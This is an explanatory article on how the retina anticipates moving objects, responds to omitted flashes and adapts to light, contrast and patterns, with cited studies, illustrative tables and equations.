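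The inhibition works because of where it lies on the dendrites. An inhibitory synapse opens a leak in the membrane, which can block an excitatory signal only if it lies between that signal and the cell body and opens first. As the bar enters the field, it moves along the dendrites towards the cell body. Inhibitory synapses further out than the excitatory ones open in time but don't lie on the signal's path, while those further in lie on the path but open too late. Once the bar passes the cell body and moves outward, the inner inhibitory synapses open first and block the excitation arriving from further out. The cell therefore responds well to the first half of the crossing and poorly to the second, whichever direction the bar comes from.

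Motion anticipation doesn't need any special wiring. Johnston and Lagnado scattered about 3,000 synapses at random over model cells, with roughly two inhibitory synapses for every excitatory one, and the cells anticipated the bar. They did so only when inhibitory synapses outnumbered excitatory ones. With a quarter as many synapses, anticipation broke down at about 0.5 millimetres per second instead of 1. When Johnston and Lagnado blocked the voltage-sensitive channels in the dendrites of real cells, the voltage still peaked 47 milliseconds early, so the dendrites' passive electrical properties are enough.

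DePiero and Borghuis (2022), in *Phase Advancing Is a Common Property of Multiple Neuron Classes*, imaged cell activity in 40 retinas from 23 mice to compare responses to moving and flashed spots. Among the OFF cells whose timing they could measure, 97 per cent began responding earlier to the moving spot than to the flash, by 103 milliseconds on average. The peak came earlier in 67 per cent, by 47 milliseconds. The figures for ON cells were similar. Even the bipolar cells released transmitter early. Drugs that block inhibitory receptors changed the size of the alpha cells' responses but not their timing.

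DePiero and Borghuis concluded that the goldfish mechanism differs from the mouse one. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured position. The goldfish times are measured from the bar's leading edge, and the mouse times from the middle of the spot. In goldfish, excitation peaks 158 milliseconds after the leading edge arrives. The bar takes 160 milliseconds to travel half its width, so this peak comes almost exactly as the middle of the bar crosses the centre, which would probably count as early by the mouse standard. When DePiero and Borghuis recalculated their OFF-cell results from the leading edge, 69 per cent of cells still started early, but only 8 per cent still peaked early.

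The difference over inhibition is harder to explain. Still, DePiero and Borghuis blocked one type of inhibitory receptor at a time, so the others could have compensated, whereas the chloride disrupted every type of inhibition at once. Their drug tests also measured the alpha cells' input currents and voltage with spiking blocked, so they would have missed adaptation of the spiking itself, to which Leonardo and Meister attributed the salamander's gain control in 2013.

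Mice also have one circuit that looks much more specialised. Trenholm and colleagues showed in 2013 that the direction-selective cells preferring upward motion are joined by gap junctions, channels that let current flow directly between cells. When an edge excites one cell, some of the current spreads to the cells ahead and brings them closer to firing. These coupled cells began firing when the edge was about 114 micrometres away, at every speed tested. Direction-selective cells without these junctions lagged more as the edge moved faster, and at 1.8 millimetres per second they began firing when the edge was 81 micrometres past the cell body.

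That is a large correction. The uncoupled cells had a delay of about 99 milliseconds, during which an edge moving at that speed travels 178 micrometres. If the coupled cells had a similar delay, the light that triggered each one must have fallen nearly 300 micrometres from its cell body, far outside its own dendrites.

These mechanisms can work together, since some bring forward the start of a response and others its peak. *A retino-cortical model of anticipation* (2024) simulates the retina and visual cortex. In the simulation, gain control advances the peak, while sideways connections start the response before the object enters the cell's receptive field. *Distinct inhibitory connectivity motifs trigger distinct forms of anticipation* (2025) models how different patterns of inhibitory wiring produce different kinds of anticipation. Its published version, *Distinct inhibitory connectivity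 motifs could trigger distinct forms of anticipation*, still treats how the retina's circuits produce these predictions as an open question.

### When the object turns round

The extrapolation becomes visible when a moving object turns sharply. Gollisch and Meister describe how the patch of active ganglion cells continues in the original direction for a few tens of milliseconds, then turns and catches up.

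The error is largest when the object reverses. Suppose it moves at 0.5 millimetres per second, and the retina corrects perfectly for a delay of 50 milliseconds. The reversal doesn't affect the ganglion cells for the first 50 milliseconds. By then their activity is 25 micrometres beyond the turning point and the object is 25 micrometres back the other way, so the error is 50 micrometres. A retina with no correction would be off by only 25 micrometres at that moment, but it would also be off by 25 micrometres whenever the object moved steadily.

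The cells near the turning point also fire a brief burst together, as Schwartz and colleagues reported in 2007 in *Synchronized Firing among Retinal Ganglion Cells Signals Motion Reversal*. Either the leading or the trailing edge of the object can trigger the burst, which follows the reversal after a fixed delay, whatever the object's speed or size and whether it is bright or dark. The same cells also fire during smooth motion, so a reversal can be detected from their synchrony but not from one cell's spikes. Schwartz and colleagues showed that a single linear filter reading out the synchrony of a group of cells could respond only to reversals.

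Gollisch and Meister suggest that the brain could use the burst as a sign that the retina's extrapolation has gone wrong. *The neural circuit mechanisms underlying the retinal response* later found that ON and OFF bipolar cells both contribute to the burst and that amacrine cells have at best a minor role. A model with gain control in the bipolar cells reproduced the firing of fast-OFF cells for every stimulus tested. Each bipolar cell needs a fixed time to recover its sensitivity after responding, so those near the turning point recover and respond again together, at a delay that doesn't depend on the object's speed. The burst therefore follows an extrapolation error, but the circuit has no stage that holds an expected position to compare with the actual one.

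This explanation puts the gain control in the bipolar cells, but Johnston and Lagnado argued that gain control there could not produce anticipation. Both accounts could be right if bipolar cells cause the reversal burst and ganglion cells cause most of the anticipation.

### Is it prediction?

The strongest evidence that motion anticipation, despite its name, does not involve working out where an object is going comes from the effect of speed. To cancel a fixed delay, the retina would have to bring the signal forward by the same number of milliseconds at every speed. In the mouse's OFF alpha cells, DePiero and Borghuis found that the excitatory current peaked 78 milliseconds early for a spot moving at 0.67 millimetres per second but only 42 milliseconds early at twice that speed. Multiplied by the speeds, these times give nearly equal distances of 52 and 56 micrometres, which is what a receptive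 field of fixed width would produce. A shift of this size offsets a 50-millisecond delay at about 1 millimetre per second, but is too large for slower objects and too small for faster ones.

An LN model with each alpha cell's measured receptive field also reproduced the timing of the peaks. Its errors were mainly at the start of the response to slow spots. DePiero and Borghuis therefore attribute the effect to the size of the linear receptive field and see no sign of a specialised predictive circuit. Many physical systems do something similar, including electronic filters with "negative group delay", whose output peaks before their input as long as the input varies smoothly. The early part of a smooth signal already reveals much of the rest, so such a filter needs no information about the future.

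DePiero and Borghuis still call the result predictive, for a reason that doesn't depend on the circuit. On average, a spike from a ganglion cell means that something is at the centre of its receptive field. If the cell fires when an object has only reached the edge of the field, the spike signals a position that the object is about to occupy.

Whether motion anticipation also counts as a computation depends on whether a later neuron can read the object's position more easily from the ganglion cells than from the photoreceptors. The strongest evidence that it can comes from the salamander, where Leonardo and Meister found that a weighted sum of the fast-OFF cells' output gave the target's extrapolated position, and that the extrapolation depended on a nonlinear circuit. In salamander and guinea pig retinas, a linear readout of more than 100 ganglion cells located a bar more precisely than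 the spacing of the photoreceptors would suggest, even though the bar moved randomly. The evidence from mouse alpha cells is weaker, because if a linear filter accounts for their timing, a brain neuron with the right weights could have got the same advance directly from the photoreceptors.

So it is fair to call the output a prediction, as long as that doesn't imply that the retina estimates an object's velocity and projects its path. The coupled cells that prefer upward motion come closest to doing that, because their correction keeps up with the object's speed, but they cover only one direction. These recordings all came from isolated retinas, so they can't show whether animals use the corrected signal to aim.

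Primates have some version of the effect. Four of the primate retina's parallel output pathways carry information about where a pattern is heading as well as where it has been, whether it is approaching, receding or moving sideways. Researchers measured how much a cell's response at one moment reveals about the stimulus up to half a second earlier or later. The amount came close to the limit set by the stimulus, and known nonlinear circuit mechanisms can account for it.

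Midget cells may be an exception. Johnston and Lagnado point out that some near the fovea receive about as many inhibitory synapses as excitatory ones, so these cells have neither the wide field nor the surplus inhibition that could shift the response. Johnston and Lagnado expect anticipation instead in cells with larger fields, which help to locate objects. If so, most fibres in the human optic nerve signal fine detail slightly late, while a minority, including those of parasol cells, signal more accurately where objects are now.

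## The omitted-stimulus response: firing when an expected flash is missing

Some retinal ganglion cells fire a burst when a regular series of full-field flashes stops, and the timing of the burst depends on when the next flash was due. Motion anticipation depends on space, because a moving object reaches the edge of a cell's receptive field before the centre. A full-field flash reaches every part of the retina at once, so the timing of the burst has to come from traces that the earlier flashes left in the circuit.

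Schwartz and colleagues described this omitted-stimulus response in salamanders and mice in *Detection and prediction of periodic patterns by the retina* (2007). A subset of ganglion cells fired strongly when a regular pattern broke, even if only one flash in the middle of a series was missing. Bullock and colleagues had already found a similar signal in fish, a voltage change about 100 milliseconds after the next flash was due, which they reported in *Event-related potentials in the retina and optic tectum of fish* (1990). The signal appeared in the retina even after they cut the optic nerve, so the retina can produce it without the brain.

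### How the burst moves with the interval

The burst comes later after a slow series of flashes than after a fast one. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), give the range for this effect as 6 to 12 flashes per second. In *Sophisticated temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells* (2008), Schwartz and Berry found that the burst's timing in tiger salamanders followed changes as small as 5 milliseconds in the interval between flashes, and that it adjusted when flashes came early.

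Two imaginary cells illustrate why this matters. One always fires 150 milliseconds after the missing flash was due, and the other always fires 250 milliseconds after the last flash. All times in the table are in milliseconds, and the bursts are timed from the last flash.

| Flashes per second | Interval between flashes | Burst, fixed delay after the missing flash | Burst, fixed delay after the last flash |
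|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 167 | 317 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| 16 | 63 | 213 | 250 |

At 10 flashes per second the two cells fire at the same moment, so an experiment at that rate alone could not tell them apart. Across several rates, a plot of burst time against the interval between flashes has a slope of 1 for the cell that follows the missing flash and 0 for the other.

An ordinary ON or OFF response behaves like the second cell, because it follows a change in brightness after a roughly constant delay. If the flashes are dark and each lasts 40 milliseconds, the last change in brightness is the return to grey, 40 milliseconds after the last flash begins, at any flash rate.

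Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, measured the slope in isolated mouse retinas, using 12 dark flashes of this kind on a grey background at 6 to 16 flashes per second. After the series ended, 143 ON cells fired, but only 40 of them met the team's threshold for an omitted-stimulus response, a shift in the burst of at least 0.7 milliseconds for each millisecond of change in the interval between flashes. These cells responded to light in several ways, so they probably belonged to several types. Earlier studies reported larger shares, but Ebert and colleagues suspect that those studies counted cells without checking the shift at several rates.

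They also tested whether the length or average darkness of the series could explain the shift. They replaced the flashes with a single dark step that matched the series in length or average darkness. Cells with an omitted-stimulus response still fired when the step ended, but the delay hardly changed.

The bursts come after the missing flash was due. At 16 flashes per second, they came between 142 and 483 milliseconds after the last flash, depending on the cell. The slowest cell therefore fired about 420 milliseconds after the missing flash was due, by which time six more flashes would have been due. Only the delay from the missing flash stays constant as the flash rate changes.

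### What a single filter can reproduce

An LN model can produce a burst at the end of a series of flashes. In the made-up example below, each dark flash first lowers an ON cell's drive and later raises it, as a biphasic filter would. The cell sums the effects of all the flashes and fires when the total exceeds 4.

| Time after the last flash (milliseconds) | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
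| Effect of one flash | −7 | −7 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total after flashes every 100 milliseconds | −2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Total after flashes every 150 milliseconds | −1 | −4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The 5 in the second row is the sum of 2 from the last flash and 3 from the flash before it, which is 250 milliseconds old by then. While the flashes continue, the total never exceeds 3 in either series, because each new flash suppresses the rebound from earlier ones. When the flashes stop, nothing suppresses the rebound, and the cell fires.

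The burst peaks 200 milliseconds after each series ends. If it were timed to the missing flash, it would peak 50 milliseconds later after the slower series, because the flash was due 50 milliseconds later. Only the start of the burst shifts, from 150 milliseconds after the faster series to 200 after the slower one, because the flash before last is more recent in the faster series and adds a little to the drive.

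Werner, Cook and Passaglia proposed a more elaborate version of this idea in 2008, in which a ganglion cell combines ON and OFF bipolar inputs that each have their own filter. The model explains why salamander cells need the ON pathway to respond to the end of a series of dark flashes. But Tanaka and colleagues point out that, like the example, it shifts the start of the burst and not its peak. In the mouse, the start is a poor guide to the timing of the missing flash, because Ebert and colleagues found that it moved by an average of only 0.39 milliseconds for each extra millisecond between flashes, with large differences between cells.

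### Resonance, several filters or a tiring synapse

Schwartz and Berry proposed that the flashes set up an oscillation in the retina, which continues after they stop and causes the burst. But a child's swing moves at its own natural rate once the pushes end, whatever their rhythm. To explain the shift in the burst's timing, the retina's oscillator would have to change its natural rate to match the flashes. Gao and colleagues showed how this could work in a 2009 model with oscillating ON bipolar cells. Later recordings from bipolar cells in Berry's laboratory did not show such oscillations.

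Tanaka and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on a neural network that several of them had helped train to imitate salamander ganglion cells. The network had learned only from natural films, but it also produced an omitted-stimulus response when shown flashes. To find out how, they calculated how much each of the network's eight kinds of filter contributed to the burst, and kept the three that contributed most. One behaved like an OFF pathway and caused the small response to each flash. The other two behaved like ON pathways and caused the burst.

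One of the ON filters responds late and briefly, so only the last flash affects it. The other peaks earlier and has a long tail, so it adds up several flashes and contributes more when they come close together. After a fast series, its early contribution makes the burst peak earlier, and after a slow series the late filter dominates. The burst's timing can therefore shift with flash rate without an oscillator or any change in connection strength. Ebert and colleagues object that it is hard to tell whether the network's shift has the right slope.

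Their own explanation relies on an inhibitory synapse that weakens with use. The model has an ON pathway that produces a rebound burst, much like the LN example, and an OFF amacrine cell that dark flashes activate. The amacrine cell's inhibition outlasts the final flash and delays the burst. Its synapse has a limited store of transmitter, and the fraction still available, $n$, changes according to

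$$\frac{dn}{dt} = k_{rec}\,(1-n) - \beta\, k_{rel}\, V\, n$$

Here $V$ is how far the amacrine cell's voltage exceeds its release threshold, $k_{rec}$ is the rate at which the store refills, and $\beta k_{rel}$ sets how fast release empties it. If $V$ stays constant, $n$ settles at

$$n = \frac{k_{rec}}{k_{rec} + \beta\, k_{rel}\, V}$$

Ebert and colleagues used values of 10 per second for $k_{rec}$, 5 per second for $k_{rel}$ and 0.0826 per millivolt for $\beta$. With these values, a voltage 3 millivolts above threshold leaves 89 per cent of the store, and one 10 millivolts above leaves 71 per cent. In their simulations, the weakening cut the inhibition by about 10 per cent after a slow series of flashes and 30 per cent after a fast one. Because inhibition delays the burst, the burst comes earlier after a fast series than after a slow one.

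### What the drug experiments support

Strychnine blocks receptors for glycine, the transmitter that one large group of amacrine cells uses. When Ebert and colleagues added it to mouse retinas, the burst remained, but its timing no longer shifted with the interval between flashes. In 12 cells from three mice, the average slope of the burst's delay against the flash interval fell from 1.13 to 0.07. The team had picked these cells for their steep slopes, so the average would probably have fallen somewhat on a second measurement even without the drug, but probably not this far.

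In the salamander, Schwartz and Berry found that the response survived when they blocked inhibition from amacrine cells, and Gollisch and Meister concluded in 2010 that the response needs no amacrine inhibition. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the mouse result, because the salamander experiments tested only whether the burst occurred, and the burst also survived in the mouse. It is still unknown whether the burst's timing follows the interval in a salamander without this inhibition, and the two species may use different mechanisms.

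The mouse result counts against any explanation in which excitation alone causes the shift, including the oscillating bipolar cells and the trained network's two ON pathways. Ebert and colleagues suggest that each of the network's filters could represent a mixture of bipolar and amacrine cells. That is reasonable, because the network learned only to match the ganglion cells' output, which many different circuits could produce.

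The evidence for the weakening itself is less direct. No available method stops a synapse from weakening without also changing its strength, so the team could test the idea only in the model. With the synapse fixed at full strength, the model reduces to an LN model and its slope drops from 1.13 to about 0.3. But the model has 19 parameters, and the team set the synapse's parameters by hand to give a slope near 1, so the match to the normal slope is weak evidence.

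A better test used a shorter series of flashes. The synapse needs several flashes to settle, so the slope in the model fell from 1.13 after 12 flashes to 0.63 after five. The measured slope also fell, from 0.84 to 0.69, but this drop was less than a third of the model's. Gabazine, which blocks the other main inhibitory transmitter, GABA, removed the shift in some cells and the whole burst in others, and results varied widely between experiments. The 2025 review *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop* accepts that glycine-releasing amacrine cells are critical, but says that the specific cells in the circuit are still unidentified.

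If the explanation is right, then to reproduce the shift, an LN model only needs to also track how far each synapse has run down. This takes about six additions and multiplications per synapse at each time step. In the trained network, two separately rectified ON filters can also produce some shift, so a weakening synapse may not be the only way to reproduce it.

### Does the circuit measure the interval?

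Ebert and colleagues found that the shift in the omitted-stimulus response depends on the length of the flashes, although the response looks like a prediction because the burst follows a flash that never came. When each flash lasted half the interval, the burst remained but the slope of the shift fell to −0.13. When they kept the flashes at 40 milliseconds and brightened the gaps between them, so that the average light level was the same at every rate, the slope was 0.74, not significantly different from the 0.89 in the original test.

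The weakening synapse offers a simple explanation for why the response followed the interval between flashes in only one of the two tests. With 40-millisecond dark flashes, the screen is dark for 64 per cent of the time at 16 flashes per second but only 24 per cent at 6, so a faster series weakens the synapse more. When each flash lasts half the interval, the screen is dark for 50 per cent of the time at every rate, and the synapse weakens by about the same amount. The circuit would then be measuring how much of the recent past was dark rather than timing the interval, and the amount of darkness indicates the interval only if the flashes have a fixed length.

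Irregular flashes also help test whether the response involves expectation, because they give no particular moment at which to expect the next flash. Bullock and colleagues report in *Dynamic properties of human visual evoked and omitted stimulus potentials* (1994) that irregular intervals made little difference to the responses of fish and reptiles, but limited evidence suggested that they eliminated the average response in people. In 1990, they had already left open whether the fish response involved any expectation, and noted that it resembles an OFF response to steady light.

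Timing of this kind does not require a nervous system either. *Characterization of Predictive Behavior of a Retina by Mutual Information* (2017) compares the retina's response with the growth of slime mould under regular changes in moisture or temperature. According to the paper, it is still unclear how the retina's response relates to its ability to predict.

The response's use to an animal is also unclear, since strong flashes across the whole visual field are rare in nature. Ebert and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may help detect more complicated patterns in real scenes, but their experiments used only flashes and steps.

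### Human eyes and "surprise" signals in the brain

The closest human evidence comes from the electroretinogram, a recording of the eye's overall electrical response to light. McAnany and Alexander (2009), in *Is there an omitted stimulus response in the human cone flicker electroretinogram?*, showed 11 people with normal sight a light that flickered smoothly at 12.5 to 100 cycles per second. Below 35 cycles per second, the eye gave only one response per cycle. At 38.5 cycles and above, an extra response followed the end of the flicker. Between 38.5 and 62.5 cycles, it came at a constant delay after the next cycle was due, and it also appeared when they left out cycles in the middle of the series.

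This meets the timing test for an omitted-stimulus response, but at much higher flicker rates than in the mouse. As the rate rises from 38.5 to 62.5 cycles per second, the interval between flashes shrinks from 26 to 16 milliseconds, so the response shifts by only about 10 milliseconds, compared with roughly 100 in the mouse. The electroretinogram mixes the signals of many cells and reflects mostly photoreceptors and bipolar cells, so it doesn't show that human ganglion cells send the response to the brain. McAnany and Alexander thought their results fitted a resonance in bipolar cells. The later bipolar recordings and the strychnine result weaken that explanation for the response to slower flicker in animals, but those experiments did not test flicker this fast in people.

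Scalp recordings also show responses to missing stimuli in the human brain. *Two different mechanisms for the detection of stimulus omission* (2016) distinguishes a fast kind, which occurs at 5 to 40 flashes per second, from a slow kind, which occurs below 1.6 flashes per second. The fast kind requires a steady gaze but not attention, and it also occurs in animals other than mammals. Its range includes the flash rates at which mouse ganglion cells respond to omissions, so the retina could be one of its sources. The slow kind spans gaps of more than 600 milliseconds, several times longer than the intervals in the retinal experiments.

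The brain also responds more strongly to an odd tone in a run of identical ones, a signal called mismatch negativity. One theory is that higher brain areas send back the expected input to be compared with the real one. The retinal circuit that Ebert and colleagues propose has no such feedback, because signals pass through it in only one direction. The burst is a rebound in the ON pathway, and the amacrine cell's inhibition only sets its timing.

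## Adaptation: how the retina changes its own code

In adaptation, the retina's recent input changes how it responds to what comes next. For example, the synapse that Ebert and colleagues think sets the timing of the mouse's omitted-stimulus response weakens after a lot of recent darkness. An LN model can't adapt, because its weights and curve never change.

The brain sends very few signals to the retina, so the light itself has to trigger these changes. The term "adaptation" covers several processes with different triggers and speeds.

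| Form | Trigger | Time scale | Where it mostly arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light adaptation | A change in the average light | Under a second to many minutes | Photoreceptors, then synapses further in |
| Contrast gain control | A change in contrast | 0.1 seconds or less | Bipolar and ganglion cells |
| Slow contrast adaptation | A lasting change in contrast | Many seconds | Synapses from bipolar to ganglion cells |
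| Pattern adaptation | A change in which patterns are common | A few seconds | The same synapses, with help from amacrine cells |
| Sensitisation (a rise in sensitivity) | A spell of high contrast | Builds up in about half a second, lasts up to several seconds | Amacrine synapses onto bipolar cells |
| Switching between OFF and ON | A sudden shift of the surrounding image | Lasts about 0.1 seconds | Wide-field amacrine cells |

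### Light: keeping signals within range

Light levels vary over a day by about nine powers of ten according to Gollisch and Meister, and by nearer twelve according to Rivlin-Etzion, Grimes and Rieke in *Flexible Neural Hardware Supports Dynamic Computations in Retina*. A spiking neuron with fixed sensitivity and a range of two powers of ten would be silent or firing as fast as it could at most of these levels. Light within a single evenly lit scene varies much less, because nearly all surfaces reflect between 3 and 90 per cent of it. The retina can therefore fit any one scene into a cell's range by matching its gain to the average light.

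Gain here means the change in firing rate for each unit of change in light. Over a wide range it falls in inverse proportion to the mean light $\bar I$, so an ON cell viewing a surface that sends it light $I$ changes its rate by

$$\Delta R = \frac{k}{\bar I}\,(I - \bar I)$$

where $k$ is a constant. If illumination $L$ falls on the scene, a surface that reflects a fraction $\rho$ sends the eye $L\rho$, and surroundings that reflect $\bar\rho$ on average send $L\bar\rho$. The formula becomes

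$$\Delta R = k\,\frac{L\rho - L\bar\rho}{L\bar\rho} = k\,\frac{\rho - \bar\rho}{\bar\rho}$$

and the illumination has cancelled out.

Suppose a pale moth that reflects 30 per cent of the light sits on a tree trunk that reflects 20 per cent, and $k$ is 40 spikes per second. At dusk, with 100 units of light, the trunk reflects 20 units and the moth 30. The gain is 40/20 = 2, so the moth adds 10 × 2 = 20 spikes per second. In sunlight, with 10,000 units, the trunk reflects 2,000 and the moth 3,000. The gain is now 0.02, and the moth again adds 20 spikes per second. If the gain had stayed at 2, the cell would have to add 2,000. The light level cancels out only if the same light falls on the object and its surroundings, so the edge of a shadow can produce the same response as a change of material.

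Much of this division happens in the photoreceptors, but other stages contribute. In starlight, a mouse ganglion cell can fire when just one of the thousands of rods that feed it absorbs a single photon. Rivlin-Etzion and colleagues calculate that, at the same gain, one photon per rod per second would drive the cell at about 1,000 spikes per second. The gain falls partly at the synapse from rod bipolar cells to AII amacrine cells. Between roughly 1 and 250 photons per rod per second, this synapse's gain is inversely proportional to the light level, partly because it runs short of vesicles, the small packets that hold its transmitter.

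Light level also changes the shape of the receptive field. Kuffler described a surround that faded in bright light, but later studies in cats and other mammals found the reverse, a surround that is weak or absent in dim light. This makes sense, because in dim light a cell gains more from pooling light than from sharpening the image. In the mouse's ON alpha cells, the surround appears abruptly at about 10 photons per rod per second, probably because a wide-field amacrine cell only then receives enough input to reach its firing threshold.

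### Contrast: a fast change and a slow one

Contrast is how widely brightness varies around its average. It is low in fog and high in a forest with patches of sun. When contrast rises, ganglion cells become less sensitive in two stages. Contrast gain control, which also contributes to motion anticipation, acts within 0.1 seconds, lowering the cells' sensitivity a little and making their responses much quicker. Over the following seconds, slow contrast adaptation lowers their sensitivity further but does not change their speed.

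Researchers worked out where contrast adaptation arises by recording from one class of retinal cell after another. Photoreceptors and horizontal cells do not change their gain when only the contrast changes. Some bipolar cells become slightly faster and less sensitive, and ganglion cells change the most. Experimenters injected current into ganglion cells and found that the cells lose some sensitivity of their own, but this accounts for only part of the effect. Contrast adaptation also persists when drugs block amacrine cells. By elimination, much of the slow change must come from the synapses between bipolar and ganglion cells.

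Gollisch and Meister's explanation is that these synapses use up their vesicles faster than they can replace them. This is the process that Ebert and colleagues proposed for an amacrine synapse, and it follows the same kind of equation. If $T$ is the time constant for refilling the store and $u$ is the fraction of the remaining store that the synapse releases each second, the fraction that remains settles at

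$$n_{\text{steady}} = \frac{1}{1+uT}$$

Measured recovery times are 5 to 10 seconds, so this example uses $T$ = 7 seconds. It also uses made-up release rates, with the synapse releasing 5 per cent of its remaining store each second at low contrast and 20 per cent at high contrast.

| Moment | Store remaining | Release, per cent of a full store per second |
|---|---|---|
| After a long time at low contrast | 74% | 3.7 |
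| Just after the switch to high contrast | 74% | 14.8 |
| After a long time at high contrast | 42% | 8.3 |
| Just after the return to low contrast | 42% | 2.1 |

The high-contrast response falls by almost half as the store runs down. When contrast drops again, release is well below its usual level, which could keep a ganglion cell below its firing threshold for several seconds. Such a synapse also adapts faster to a rise in contrast than to a fall, with time constants of 2.9 and 5.2 seconds in this example. Hosoya, Baccus and Meister note in *Dynamic predictive coding by the retina* (2005) that animals from flies to humans show this asymmetry.

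When Gollisch and Meister proposed this explanation in 2010, nobody had directly measured transmitter release during contrast adaptation. Johnston, Seibel and colleagues came close in *A Retinal Circuit Generating a Dynamic Predictive Code for Oriented Features* (2019), using a fluorescent sensor to watch transmitter arriving at ganglion cells in live zebrafish larvae. Under a steadily flickering pattern, release fell by 49 per cent over 10 seconds. About 60 per cent of the fall had a time constant of 0.2 seconds, and the rest had a time constant of 4.2 seconds.

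The two speeds probably have different uses. Fast gain control settles within a single fixation, or pause of the eyes, so it can adjust each ganglion cell to whatever its receptive field has just landed on. The slow change averages over many fixations, so it can measure the contrast of the whole scene, which fast gain control is too quick to do. The slow change also makes people less sensitive after they stare at a high-contrast pattern. Physiologists once attributed this to the visual cortex, but recordings that compared retina and cortex in the same experiment showed that the cortex inherits some of its contrast adaptation from the retina.

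### Patterns: the horizontal and vertical stripes experiment

Hosoya and colleagues asked whether the retina also adapts to the kind of pattern it sees. They showed isolated salamander retinas flickering stripes, either horizontal or vertical, with the same brightness, contrast and fineness. After each 13.5 seconds of stripes, they showed a neutral flicker for 1.5 seconds and fitted an LN model to the retina's responses to that flicker. The neutral flicker was of the same kind in both conditions, so any difference between the fitted weights had to come from the preceding stripes.

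They summarised each cell's change with an adaptation index,

$$\alpha = \frac{S_H(V)/S_H(H)}{S_V(V)/S_V(H)}$$

where $S_H(V)$ is the cell's sensitivity to horizontal stripes after adapting to vertical ones, and the other terms follow the same pattern. An index of 1 means no selective change, and a higher index means that the cell turned down its response to whichever stripes it had been seeing. The index was significantly above 1 in 41 per cent of 39 salamander cells and 38 per cent of 34 rabbit cells. The changes were typically between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold. In a similar test with checkerboards, they developed over about 3 seconds.

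Besides stripes, the retina adapted to checkerboards as opposed to uniform flicker, to flicker that tended to repeat or reverse itself after 60 milliseconds, and to patterns in which one set of squares copied another after a delay. Just over 40 per cent of the salamander cells adapted in each of the four tests. Fast-OFF cells adapted in all four, while slow-OFF cells adapted only to the purely spatial patterns.

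An obvious explanation is that some bipolar cells prefer vertical stripes and tire when they see too many. Hosoya and colleagues tested this by mapping the receptive fields of ten salamander bipolar cells. The fields were nearly round, and the cells preferred one orientation over the other by a factor of only 1.06. The team therefore suggested that amacrine synapses onto the ganglion cell change strength according to

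$$\tau\,\frac{da_j}{dt} = -a_j - \beta\,\langle y\,x_j\rangle$$

Here $a_j$ is the adjustable weight on input $x_j$ (negative values mean inhibition), $y$ is the ganglion cell's activity, and the angle brackets mean an average over the recent past. Under vertical stripes, the points above and below the centre brighten and dim along with it. The average product of their input and the cell's activity is positive, so inhibition from them grows. The points on either side brighten when the centre dims, so inhibition from them weakens. The cell becomes less sensitive to vertical stripes and more sensitive to horizontal ones. As this model predicts, blocking inhibition with drugs eliminated the pattern adaptation. But nobody had found amacrine synapses that follow such a rule.

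Gollisch and Meister's 2010 version of the model needs only the vesicle depletion that already explains contrast adaptation. It works because a bipolar cell has several output terminals, and amacrine cells can inhibit each one separately.

1. Two terminals carry the same signal from the centre of the field. One receives inhibition from an amacrine cell to the side, and the other from an amacrine cell above.
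2. Under vertical stripes, the side position flickers in opposition to the centre, so its inhibition arrives when the centre is quiet and the first terminal releases freely. The position above flickers in step with the centre, so its inhibition blocks the second terminal.
3. After several seconds, the first terminal has used up much of its store, while the second has refilled.
4. When the stripes turn horizontal, the second terminal releases freely from a nearly full store, and the ganglion cell responds strongly.

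This example uses the same release rates as the contrast example, 20 per cent per second for a free terminal and 5 per cent for a blocked one. After long exposure to vertical stripes, the release is as follows, again in per cent of a full store per second.

| Test pattern | Terminal that prefers vertical (store 42%) | Terminal that prefers horizontal (store 74%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | 8.3 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
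| Horizontal stripes | 2.1 | 14.8 | 16.9 |

After horizontal stripes the totals swap, so the adaptation index is (16.9/12.0)², or about 2, which is within the measured range. In the model, the preference exists only in the terminals, which explains why recordings from bipolar cell bodies showed no preference for either orientation. A ganglion cell typically receives input from 10 to 100 terminals, and a full model would have to track each terminal's store separately.

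Johnston and colleagues' zebrafish recordings support the wiring in this model. Of 606 bipolar synapses onto 27 ganglion cells, 47 per cent preferred an orientation, and blocking inhibition removed nearly all of the strongest preferences. Six of the 27 cells received synapses with different preferences, as the model requires.

But depletion was too slow to explain the ganglion cells' output. In the cells that signalled every change of orientation, the response fell by 92 per cent in about a quarter of a second. Johnston and colleagues attribute this fast drop to amacrine cells that receive the same excitation as the ganglion cell and inhibit the ganglion cell a moment later. They could test this only in a model, because a drug that blocked the inhibition would also have removed the terminals' orientation preferences.

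### Cells that become more sensitive

A population that only adapted in this way would be nearly blind to faint patterns for several seconds after each drop in contrast. Kastner and Baccus (2011), in *Coordinated dynamic encoding in the retina using opposing forms of plasticity*, found that some ganglion cells do the opposite. When a flickering screen went from high to low contrast, most cells fell silent and slowly recovered, but these fired more than usual for a few seconds. They made up 32 per cent of the salamander cells, 21 per cent of the rabbit cells and 12 per cent of the mouse cells, though the rabbit and mouse figures are based on only eight and five sensitising cells.

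The salamander's sensitising cells were about twice as sensitive just after the drop in contrast as they were ten seconds later. But after a switch to high contrast, they fired at 98 per cent of their maximum rate, so they could hardly signal anything stronger, whereas the adapting cells reached only 79 per cent. Kastner and Baccus also calculated how well the cells' responses could distinguish similar stimuli. A drop in contrast reduced this ability by 44 per cent for the adapting cells alone, but by 17 per cent for both groups together.

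The two groups are also hard to tell apart with standard tests. Among the salamander's fast-OFF cells, adapting and sensitising cells had very similar receptive fields and responded to the same moments of the flicker, so a white-noise map would have grouped them together. But each group covered the retina with its own regular spacing, which is one of the criteria for a separate cell type.

According to *Opposite forms of adaptation in mouse visual cortex*, adaptation and sensitisation both begin in the terminals of bipolar cells. Adaptation occurs when a terminal runs short of vesicles. Sensitisation occurs when the amacrine cells that inhibit the terminal become less effective, so the terminal releases more vesicles.

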